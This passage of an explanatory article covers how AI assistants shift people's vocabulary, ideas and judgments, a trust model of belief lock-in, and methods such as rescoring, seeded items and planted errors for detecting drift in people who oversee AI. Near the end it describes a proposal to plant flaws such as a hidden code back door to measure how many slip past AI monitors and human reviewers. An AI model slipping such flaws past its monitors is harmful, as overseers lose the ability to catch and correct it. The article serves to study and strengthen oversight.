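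Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a game where they had to pick out one of six pictures from a chatbot's description. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", which the researchers assigned at random. After each round, participants described the picture aloud in their own words.

The participants then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. When asked to choose between the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

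People also pick up words from each other in conversation to a similar extent, but a chatbot talks to millions of people. The experiment ended within one session, so it can't show how long people keep using the words. People also had little reason to resist saying "mug" instead of "cup", since the change had no downside for them.

### How "delve" went out of fashion

By 2026, podcasters said "delve" less often than would have been expected without ChatGPT. The decline began around mid-2024, as people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI text and OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free. Speakers may have started to avoid the word, and newer models also used it less. Research abstracts edited by GPT-5 contained "delve" less often than the human originals.

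*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a theoretical paper on language change, covers both explanations. A word that models use heavily can acquire a social meaning because it sounds "AI-like". Changes in human speech usually spread gradually from person to person, but a model update can abruptly change the language that many people see.

The decline in the use of "delve" suggests that people can reverse a drift once they can identify it. But the use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated, perhaps because fewer people associate these words with AI. A team leader who learns that a stock phrase comes from the assistant can stop using it, but an omission, such as a helpful clause left out of a letter, is harder to trace to the assistant because there is no telltale word to notice.

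### Ideas, stories and cultural style

People who work with AI also produce more similar ideas and stories. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one, readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were more alike. In another, ideas developed with ChatGPT clustered more closely than those developed without it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most such research looks at people who remain in charge and take suggestions from an AI. It examines what happens to diversity when the AI does most of the writing and a person contributes at only one stage.

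AI suggestions can also pull writers towards another culture's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some had an AI autocomplete tool. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it, out of a maximum of 1. Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than Americans' writing moved towards the Indians'.

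The emails are especially informative because they gave writers little occasion to mention Indian food or festivals. A classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote them without AI, but only 60 per cent of the time when they used it. Essays written with AI were also less detailed. One Indian participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with AI wrote about family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". But the tool supplied about half the text in the Indian participants' essays, so the study doesn't show whether using it changes how people write without it.

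*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) proposes comparing essays written by students alone, by AI alone and by students with AI, to see whether the joint essays resemble the AI's, fall between the AI's and the students', or form a separate group. Detecting drift in the students would also require essays written without AI by students who have previously used it.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 61 university students. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and the rest worked alone. ChatGPT made the first group's ideas more creative, but the advantage largely disappeared when they lost access to it. Thirty days after the experiment, everyone listed unusual uses for a sponge without AI. The average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the control group, although the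 groups had been almost equal at the start. This is direct evidence of drift in people's unaided work, but the sample was small and the last measurement used a single task.

### Measures that show more variety

Not every measure shows writing becoming more uniform. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had written or helped to write roughly 35 per cent of new websites by mid-2025, and that these sites were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than other sites. But it found no significant loss of stylistic variety as AI text spread, although 83 per cent of the Americans surveyed believed that distinct writing styles were disappearing.

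The effect of AI text on variety also depends on how varied the existing text is. According to *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI rewrites of news articles increased variety where existing coverage was fairly uniform and reduced it where coverage was more varied. Greater variety didn't mean more information, and in one comparison the AI rewrites left out names of people, places and organisations at more than twice the rate of human adaptations.

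Texts can use a wide vocabulary and still resemble one another. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions increased the range of words in Indian participants' essays to about the level of American participants' essays, which removed a difference between the two groups. Similarly, varied wording in the assistant's letters would not mean that they offered customers varied arguments.

### From words to values

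Someone who starts saying "meticulous" does not necessarily care more about careful work. People choose words quickly and mostly without reflection, but they may have reasons for their moral standards and colleagues who share them. The 44 per cent rise in "delve" in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied therefore cannot be used to estimate how far people's values have moved. The rise is also small in absolute terms, from about three uses per million words to about four.

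Words become more or less common for many reasons other than AI. In the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. Those words followed events, but the researchers point out that the words typical of ChatGPT have no obvious connection to events or to AI as a subject.

The language studies show that people can absorb an AI's habits without noticing, and that the effect can be large enough to detect across a population. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking might spread in the same way. To find out, researchers would need a record of moral judgments similar to the podcast archive, with years of comparable answers from before and after AI came into wide use, on questions where the AI's leaning is known. A loss of diversity on value-laden topics would matter more for oversight than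 any change in vocabulary.

### Later models learn from the shifted language

Hardt's result about fresh data requires a source that the model doesn't influence. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an "independent external anchor" for training, which would rule out new human writing as that source. Developers can filter out text that AI wrote, but this won't remove AI's influence on text that people wrote themselves. Text archived before ChatGPT avoids the problem, but it grows out of date.

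Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly base model training. They think the later stages will probably be unaffected, because those mostly use newly generated data or feedback from tasks. But the raters in preference training read and hear the same shifted language as everyone else.

Some of the words that models overuse may come from preference training, according to earlier research that Anderson and colleagues cite. If so, the tastes of a fairly small group of raters could spread through a model into the speech of millions of people, and then influence the judgments of later raters. No study has traced a word through this whole loop. The decline of "delve" in newer models suggests that developers can interrupt the loop for habits they have noticed.

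### People whom AI reaches through others

About half of American adults say they use chatbots, according to Bestvater and colleagues. The other half still read websites, receive emails and talk to people who use AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that people can be affected just by interacting with AI-generated text. Sourati and colleagues suggest that AI might have influenced news writing indirectly, through changing norms, as well as through direct use, but they did not test this.

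Yakura and colleagues simulate how such influence could spread. In their simulation, people copy the words of those they are connected to, and one source always uses the same word. The word spreads much further when that source is a hub connected to many people, as a chatbot is, than when the source is an ordinary speaker. It also reaches people who have no contact with the hub. Nobody has measured how much of the real change in language reached people this way.

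Indirect influence makes it harder to measure AI's effect by comparing users with non-users. Suppose two years with the assistant have moved the claims team's standard by 10 points. Colleagues in another department never use it, but they read the team's letters, and their standard has moved by 4 points. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 6 points. If the colleagues had moved by 8, the comparison would show an effect of only 2, although AI would have changed the company more.

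Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing words instead of people, so they needed words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses rather than speakers it had never reached. The insurer could similarly check whether the team's tolerance has grown more for faults common in the assistant's letters than for faults the assistant never makes. That comparison could reveal the assistant's influence even if everyone in the company had read its letters, unless getting used to some faults had made people more tolerant of all of them.

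## How mutual trust between people and AI can fix a shared false belief

A shared belief may be harder to drop than a word like "delve", which podcasters picked up from ChatGPT, because anyone who doubts the belief finds that the AI and most other people agree with it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a model of how such agreement can form around a mistake. People learn from an AI, the AI learns from them, and each treats the other's view as independent evidence. If they trust each other enough, the result is lock-in, a state in which a belief or value is dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

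### How evidence gets counted twice

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who need to know the average cost of repairing a burst pipe. Each handler sees one repair bill a week. The bills vary widely but average out to the true figure. The handlers don't talk to each other, but they all consult an AI assistant that learns from their estimates.

A belief in the model consists of an estimate and a degree of confidence, which we can count in bills. A handler who has seen p bills, and hears from an assistant with confidence q, arrives at

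new estimate = (p × own average + λ2 q × assistant's estimate) / (p + λ2 q)

and a new confidence of p + λ2 q. Here λ2 is the handler's trust in the assistant. At 1 the handler takes the assistant's confidence at face value, and at 0.1 the handler counts only a tenth of it. The assistant's trust in each handler is λ1. This is the correct way to combine two sources if they are independent.

Let trust be 0.11 in both directions. To keep the counting simple, each handler sees one bill and then no more:

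1. Each handler starts with a confidence of 1.
2. The assistant learns from all 100 handlers and reaches a confidence of 100 × 0.11 × 1 = 11.
3. Each handler adds 0.11 × 11 = 1.21 to their own 1, which makes 2.21. So far the exchange is mostly useful, since nearly all of the 1.21 comes from other people's bills.
4. The assistant learns from the handlers again and reaches 100 × 0.11 × 2.21 = 24.3. Nobody has seen a new bill, but the assistant's confidence has more than doubled.
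5. Each handler adds 0.11 × 24.3 to their own 1 and reaches 3.67.

The error starts at step 4. The handlers share only their overall view, so the assistant can't separate what they learned from bills from what they learned from the assistant. The handlers make the same mistake with the assistant's answer, which contains their own views. Qiu and colleagues think real users and developers do something similar, because users see a chatbot as an objective third party and developers treat people's preferences as if the model had not influenced them.

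### The threshold

Each round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2, where N is the number of agents including the AI. With N = 101, trust of 0.09 each way gives 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and trust of 0.11 gives 1.21. This small difference decides whether the confidence levels off:

| Round trips | Handler's confidence, trust 0.09 | Handler's confidence, trust 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
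| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 34 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 256 |

After 20 round trips at the higher trust, each handler is as confident as if they had seen 256 bills, although only 100 exist.

In the full model, people keep gathering new evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is below 1, everyone's belief still reaches the truth. If the product is above 1, the probability that everyone's belief reaches the truth is zero. At exactly 1, beliefs reach the truth but people become overconfident. A similar result holds when trust differs between people and changes slowly over time.

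"False" here means only that the belief is not exactly right. If single bills typically differ from the average by 1,000 euros, a calculation from the model's equations puts the final error of handlers with trust of 0.11 at about 20 euros. Their final figure is as accurate as an average of about 2,100 bills, which is good enough for most purposes.

The harm comes mainly when the world changes. Suppose builders raise their prices by 500 euros after 50 weeks. Handlers with trust of 0.11 would raise their estimate by only about 4 euros, however many new bills they saw, because the earliest bills influence their estimate most. Handlers with trust of 0.09 would gradually catch up with the new price. An early bias shared by the whole group would also persist with trust of 0.11.

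The threshold looks easy to cross in the example because the AI adds up 100 people's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/100 and the product would be λ2, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a large population does not automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. Nobody seems to have measured either kind of trust in the model's units.

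### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions taken from the online debating forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model played an authority that saw the group's opinions and formed its own view. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

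One of the four topics was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In one exchange, a simulated person who thought Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride switched sides after the authority said that staying showed resilience and dedication. The group's opinions began in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The groups in all four topics converged on about 0.1 or 0.9.

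The loss of variety fits the hypothesis, but the extreme endpoints need another explanation. In the mathematical model, the final belief is a weighted average of early evidence, so a group that starts out evenly divided should end up near the middle. The instructions may have pushed the simulated people towards the extremes by telling them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. The instructions also described the authority as an expert. The simulated people never received new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether it would have changed their minds.

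### What people asked ChatGPT about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They reasoned that if the loop entrenches beliefs, the range of ideas in people's own messages should shrink before lock-in is complete.

They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation, and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad ones near the root. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If that branch is usually large, people are writing about unrelated things. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

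Among these value-laden concepts, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden subjects. If people's ideas had been narrowing in general, the diversity of value-laden concepts should have fallen with both models.

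The second test used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. It fitted one curve to diversity before the site switched to a new model version and another to diversity afterwards, then compared their slopes at the switch. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should alter the trend smoothly, so a sharp bend on the day of the switch suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches in the data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. Other measures mostly agreed, except at the later GPT-3.5 switch, where the results were mixed.

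The design fails if something else changes abruptly at the same time as a switch. A news event could concentrate people's questions on one subject, or a new version could attract users with particular interests. Releases by competing companies are a less likely cause, because they did not coincide with these switches.

Even if the new versions caused the bends, they may not have done so through the feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data. If it is better at one kind of task, people may use it more for that task, which would make their messages more alike even if their beliefs stayed the same. The researchers also had no evidence that OpenAI trained these versions on WildChat's conversations. They assumed that the site's users resembled ChatGPT users in general.

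To check whether individual users changed over time, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent and adjusted for language, time and other factors. On all six measures, each user's diversity was lower after more version changes, but the result was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). The six measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be. Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support and their evidence preliminary. That seems fair for the narrowing of what people wrote about, but the data contain almost nothing about whether anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change. They suggest a stronger test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot answers for randomly chosen users.

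### Why fresh evidence does not rescue the group

The handlers' failure to learn from new bills seems to contradict Hardt's model, in which even a weak but stable signal eventually determines where retraining ends up. The bills are such a signal, because they are accurate, they arrive every week, and the assistant cannot influence them.

The difference lies in how much weight the loop carries. In Hardt's model, regularization keeps the previous model's weight below a fixed limit, so the signal keeps its share in every round. Among the handlers, borrowed confidence can multiply while their own evidence grows by only one bill a week. The next table shows how much of a handler's confidence rests on bills they have seen themselves:

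| Week | Trust 0.09 | Trust 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 9% |
| 50 | 23% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 21% | 0.01% |

At the lower level of trust, the share levels off at 19 per cent and the bills keep correcting the belief, as the stable signal does in Hardt's model. At the higher level, a handler who has seen 100 bills by week 100 is as confident as if they had seen about 750,000.

As with Hardt's language models trained partly on fresh text, the old error disappears completely only if the fresh share doesn't shrink too fast. The shares in the right-hand column shrink too fast, so part of the old error remains forever.

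Collecting more evidence of the same kind would not help the group notice a rise in prices any sooner. If each handler saw ten bills a week, the borrowed confidence would also be ten times as large, so the proportions in the table would stay the same. The group would, however, lock in to a more accurate figure.

Retraining a real AI is probably closer to Hardt's model, because a reward model fitted to new ratings does not add its old confidence to them. People might still become surer each time an assistant agrees with them, and their confidence has no built-in limit.

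Limiting confidence does not guarantee a correct belief either. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and of an AI trained on the whole population. The weights always add up to one, so confidence can't multiply. But people receive evidence only at the start, so they can't later correct a bad average. If members of a majority group talk mostly to each other, their views count for too much, and an AI that retrains quickly on those views can reinforce the imbalance.

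### What breaks the loop

People could trust the AI less to allow for its view not being fully independent of theirs. For the 100 handlers, reducing trust from 0.11 to 0.09 is enough. With a million users and an AI that adds up their confidence, trust in both directions would have to be below 0.001, which is hardly practical. Capping the weight people give the AI's view works better. If no handler gave it more weight than 100 bills, a handler who had seen 100 bills would get at most half of their confidence from the AI, and that share would keep falling as they saw more bills.

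Developers could also prevent the double counting by training the AI only on what people learned independently. The handlers would report what their bills showed, but not the overall view they formed after consulting the assistant. In preference training, raters would give their judgment before seeing the AI's. In the laboratory, though, people's first answers also shifted after they had worked with a biased AI, so these judgments may not be fully independent.

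Retraining less often may also help. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, if the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting people's views in its training improve on having no AI across a range of social networks and patterns of AI use. If it updates too quickly, essentially no weighting does. The range matters because a designer rarely knows exactly who listens to whom.

Evidence that bypasses the AI can reveal a mistake if people keep it separate from the shared belief. Even above the threshold, the average of a handler's own bills still approaches the truth. The evidence is lost only when the handler mixes it with a belief held with far too much confidence. If the insurer averaged one month's 400 new bills without looking at the shared estimate, the result would be accurate to about 50 euros, enough to clearly show a 500-euro rise. There may be no comparable data for judging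 whether a letter is fair. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from people, as other forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are.

Another option is to use several dissimilar AIs. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. They retrained the models for ten rounds on text the whole group produced, and tested how well they predicted real text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but groups of four did best over all ten, and a larger group did best over 20. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text helped the single model most. No people took part, so the experiment supports using diverse models to protect against models' errors, which may differ from errors that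 people and models share.

Existing chatbots may offer less variety than their number suggests. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) warned of "knowledge collapse" and reported that even the most varied model tested, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than a Google search. The underlying study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), compared about 70 million claims from 27 models on 155 topics. It found that variety had increased substantially over three years, and that letting models draw on retrieved web pages could increase it further. It did not test whether people's beliefs had narrowed.

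Several AIs protect against lock-in only if they learn from different people. If the insurer gave each half of its handlers a separate assistant, trust of 0.11 would produce 50 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.61 in each half, safely below the threshold. If all 100 handlers consulted both assistants and both learned from all 100, the figure would be 2.42, double the 1.21 for a single shared assistant. A second brand of assistant trained on the same handlers' estimates could therefore make lock-in more likely, even if its answers looked different from the first's. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a related conclusion. In their model, local AIs improve learning when each specialises in one topic and learns from people who know about it, and replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

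## Unexposed people and repeated test items as baselines

The insurer can't use repair bills to check whether a letter is fair, but it can compare the claims team's judgments with those of people who have hardly used AI, or with judgments the team made before it had the assistant.

### A panel of people with little exposure

Suppose the insurer recruits a panel of people with little exposure to AI and has them judge the same letters as the claims team, without telling either group who or what wrote them. Both groups judge one batch when the assistant is new and another batch two years later:

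| Share of letters approved | First batch | Second batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims team | 70% | 68% | −2 points |
| Panel | 62% | 50% | −12 points |

The letters have hardly changed according to the team's figures, but have become much worse according to the panel's. Subtracting the panel's change from the team's gives −2 − (−12) = 10, so the team has become 10 points more lenient relative to the panel. Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences.

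The panel was stricter from the start, but the subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups. Comparing only the second batch would have shown a gap of 18 points, 8 of which were not due to drift. The subtraction also removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a new law that leads everyone to expect shorter letters. It can't remove a change that affects only one group. If news stories about wrongly refused claims made the panel suspicious of insurers but not the team, the calculation would count the panel's suspicion as leniency in the team.

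### How many people it takes

To tell apart two approval rates p and q, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people who give one judgment each. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. A fall in approval from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 1,370 people per group. A fall from 70 to 69 per cent takes about 33,000. Difference-in-differences compares four approval rates instead of two, so detecting a 5-point shift between team and panel takes about 2,700 people in each group each time.

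A study needs fewer people if each judges several letters, though one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, 200 people judging 20 letters each provide about as much information as 1,370 people judging one each. Few insurers have 200 claims handlers to spare, but a vendor could combine the teams of many customers.

Having the same people judge the same letters twice helps even more. Suppose 10 per cent of their answers change from approval to rejection the second time, and 5 per cent change the other way. Approval again falls from 70 to 65 per cent, but about 470 repeated judgments are enough to detect the drop if they are independent of one another.

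### Rescoring old work

Educational testing has used repeated judgments for decades, because graders may become stricter or more lenient between uses of a question. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual check, called trend scoring. Today's graders score some answers from an earlier test, and the testing organisation compares their scores with the original ones.

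The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has its current graders rescore a pool of answers from a previous assessment. Under the rule in NAEP's *t statistics*, the supervisor divides the average change in score by its standard error. If the result lies outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, grading stops until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, which is usually to discuss the answers with the graders or retrain them. With large samples, the rule also flags about 15 per cent of comparisons that should have passed. That seems acceptable, since a needless pause takes only a few hours and an undetected shift could distort a national trend.

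The choice of which old answers to rate again can make standards seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose that when the assistant was new, a second handler approved 85 per cent of the letters that a first handler had approved. If today's team rereads those same approved letters and also approves 85 per cent, approval seems to have fallen from 100 per cent, although standards are the same. Rereading only rejected letters would make approval seem to rise. Donoghue and Sgammato show that identical grading can look stricter, more lenient or unchanged, depending on which answers the organisation selects. They recommend comparing today's scores with a second set of scores given at the time of the original test. To make this comparison later, an AI developer has to collect two independent ratings of each answer at the start.

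In large testing programmes, whole groups of graders have often drifted only slightly. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) found only random variation between old and new scores on an English test. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that graders became slightly stricter on short English answers, and stricter on some qualities of essays but more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

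Individual graders are less steady than large groups. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual characteristics such as severity did not stay stable. Standards can also shift within one exam. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in a clinical exam scored the same recorded performances 6.2 per cent lower when they saw them late in the sequence. A developer that relies on a handful of raters for a specialised subject therefore can't assume they will be as stable as a large group.

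### Repeated items in AI evaluation

Chatbot Arena's unchanged pairs of models served as repeated items, though nobody had planned this. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues used pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Most of the drift was common to all the models, so a modest set of fixed items could correct judgments of the others. The correction would work less well if people had grown tolerant of only one kind of fault, because the fixed items would have to contain that fault.

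Companies that evaluate AI without repeated items can't make this correction. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. The average score hardly changed between March and August 2026, but a stricter reviewer had joined in May. The two reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so the researchers could adjust for their difference in strictness. After this adjustment, they found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation.

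Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that drift shared by both reviewers would be indistinguishable from a change in the agent. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is consistent with a real improvement. Asking both reviewers in August to rescore some interviews from March would have been a more direct test. Rescoring would matter most for questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. The reviewers differed widely on these questions but largely agreed about events such as a frozen video.

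A check based on repeated items needs many of them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used 80 hidden repeats to check each of two people who labelled text from research papers. One of them labelled 5.6 per cent of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second. On the repeats, that person added the label "annoying" to two items and removed it from none, which is too few changes to show whether the rise came from a change in the person or in the text.

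### Seeding known items into the queue

Trend scoring compares one year's graders with another's, while exam boards in England use seeding to check graders while they mark. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking starts and agree on a mark for each. The marking system randomly mixes these seeds into the real work. An examiner whose mark is very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the exam board may recheck their earlier marking.

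*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) gives the usual share of seeds as about 5 per cent. On physics seeds in 2015, examiners gave exactly the agreed mark about 95 per cent of the time, and were too lenient almost as often as they were too severe. Most physics questions were short and fairly objective. Agreement was lower on questions worth more marks, so seeds that test whether a letter is fair would probably produce many more disagreements.

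Seeding can show that an examiner's marking has drifted from the senior examiners' standard, but not that the senior examiners' standard has changed. An AI developer could avoid this weakness by keeping the original ratings of a few thousand answers, removing dates and model names from the answers, and mixing some of them into every rater's queue each month. If approval of these old answers rises, the raters' standard has changed. The developer can then subtract the shift from the raters' scores for new answers, or find out what caused it before training on those scores.

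A rater who handles 200 answers a month would see about 10 seeds. That is too few to judge one rater on a single month, since someone who agrees with the original rating 80 per cent of the time could easily agree on only six of them or on all ten. Results for a whole team, or for one rater over a year, are much more informative.

### Planted errors and false alarms

Some seeds contain a deliberate fault to test whether overseers still catch errors. Airport security has long used similar tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take further training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could likewise trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for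 someone who oversees an AI agent. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

Planted errors should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55 per cent of the four-point errors but only 29 per cent of the two-point errors. Obvious errors mainly test whether someone is paying attention. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), some people passed the attention checks in an image-labelling task even though their accuracy changed gradually during the session.

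The share of errors caught means little without the share of good work wrongly rejected, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose a handler used to catch 70 per cent of planted errors and now catches 90 per cent, while false alarms have risen from 5 to 20 per cent. The handler's sensitivity, or ability to tell bad work from good, has hardly changed (from 2.2 to 2.1), but the handler objects more readily. In 1,000 letters of which 10 are bad, the handler now catches two more bad letters and wrongly rejects about 150 more good ones.

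False alarms are hard to count in ordinary work because a rejected letter may have been bad. The insurer therefore also needs seeds that several people have carefully checked and found acceptable. *EduPanel* used outputs known to be correct for this purpose, and reports a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and an overall catch rate of 44 per cent.

The number of planted errors also affects the result. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also reports for baggage screening. A test in which one letter in ten is faulty may therefore exaggerate how many faults the team catches when the real rate is one in 500. Making planted errors a permanent part of the normal work may reduce this problem and might even keep people more alert.

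An overseer may also notice an error and let it through because they don't mind it. If a letter leaves out a clause that would help the customer, the insurer can ask the handler afterwards whether the clause was there. If the handler knows it was missing but approved the letter anyway, their standard has changed, and more practice at spotting omissions won't help.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The combined catch rate could be high even if the reviewers caught almost nothing, so the companies would also have to test the reviewers separately.

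### Holdout groups and time away from AI

People who choose not to use AI differ from those who use it, but random assignment avoids this problem. Online platforms often keep a small, random holdout group of users on an older version of a product for months to measure the combined effect of many changes. Similarly, an insurer with 200 claims handlers could randomly choose 20 to keep writing letters without AI, and have all 200 judge the same 20 letters each quarter. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, this could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. Detecting smaller differences would require a larger holdout group or several quarters of results.

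The insurer has to set up the group before it introduces the assistant, because people who have used it for a year are no longer unexposed. It also has to accept that 20 handlers may work more slowly than their colleagues, and that some will use AI at home anyway.

Rotation gives everyone some time without AI. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union already limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, because performance may decline during the task. For people who oversee AI, Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between doing the same task with and without AI assistance.

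Breaks probably restore attention much faster than they restore standards. In one experiment, shifts in moral judgment lasted at least two weeks. If a standard moves 2 per cent of the remaining way back each month, three months away from AI would undo about 6 per cent of a shift, and half of the shift would remain after almost three years. A handler who judges letters the same way before and after a three-month break may therefore not have drifted, or the break may have been too short to reverse the drift.

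Rotation may help more by slowing drift than by reversing it. The overseer in the earlier example has a standard that closes a tenth of the gap each month, and objects at a gap of 10 points. If this person spends half of each month away from AI, and their standard doesn't move during that time, they adapt half as fast. The fastest drift they would never object to then falls from 1 point a month to 0.5.

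### Why these baselines can fail

People who avoid AI are probably the easiest panel to recruit, but also the one whose ratings are hardest to interpret. Some avoid AI because they distrust it, and their distrust may grow over the same two years in which the team gets used to the assistant. Hiding the source of the letters helps only if the panel can't guess it from the style. The insurer could also recruit people with different amounts of exposure to AI and check whether leniency rises steadily with use, although people who like AI may also use it more.

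Unexposed people may not understand the work. Someone who has never handled a claim may approve a well-written letter without noticing that it leaves out a relevant clause. Retired claims handlers would notice, at least until the policies change. The insurer could also train panel members on the policy, using letters that people wrote before the insurer adopted the assistant.

AI also influences people through other people, so a panel can drift without using AI. Rescoring can help detect this. In the example at the start of the section, the team became 10 points more lenient relative to the panel. Suppose the team also rejudges the first batch of letters and now approves 84 per cent of it instead of 70. Its standard has moved by 14 points, so the panel's must have moved by about 4 in the same direction. The panel can check this by rejudging the first batch too. Its approval rate should rise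 from 62 to about 66 per cent. The calculation assumes that drift affects old and new letters equally.

Panels also become less useful as baselines over time, because every AI-written letter they judge adds to their exposure. Replacing members keeps the panel's direct exposure low, but new members bring the current standards of the wider population, as Chatbot Arena's later voters did. A sensible compromise is to give each member few letters, replace part of the panel every year, and have old and new members judge some of the same letters. If the two groups disagree, the insurer at least knows that one group's standards have changed.

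People may remember old items and repeat their earlier answers to be consistent, which would hide drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, participants did not know that one idea would be repeated, and half of them saw it again within about three weeks. Longer gaps and a larger pool of items reduce this risk. People can also recognize an item as old by its style. A letter in the style of a two-year-old model may look clumsy beside current ones, and handlers may rate it lower for that reason alone.

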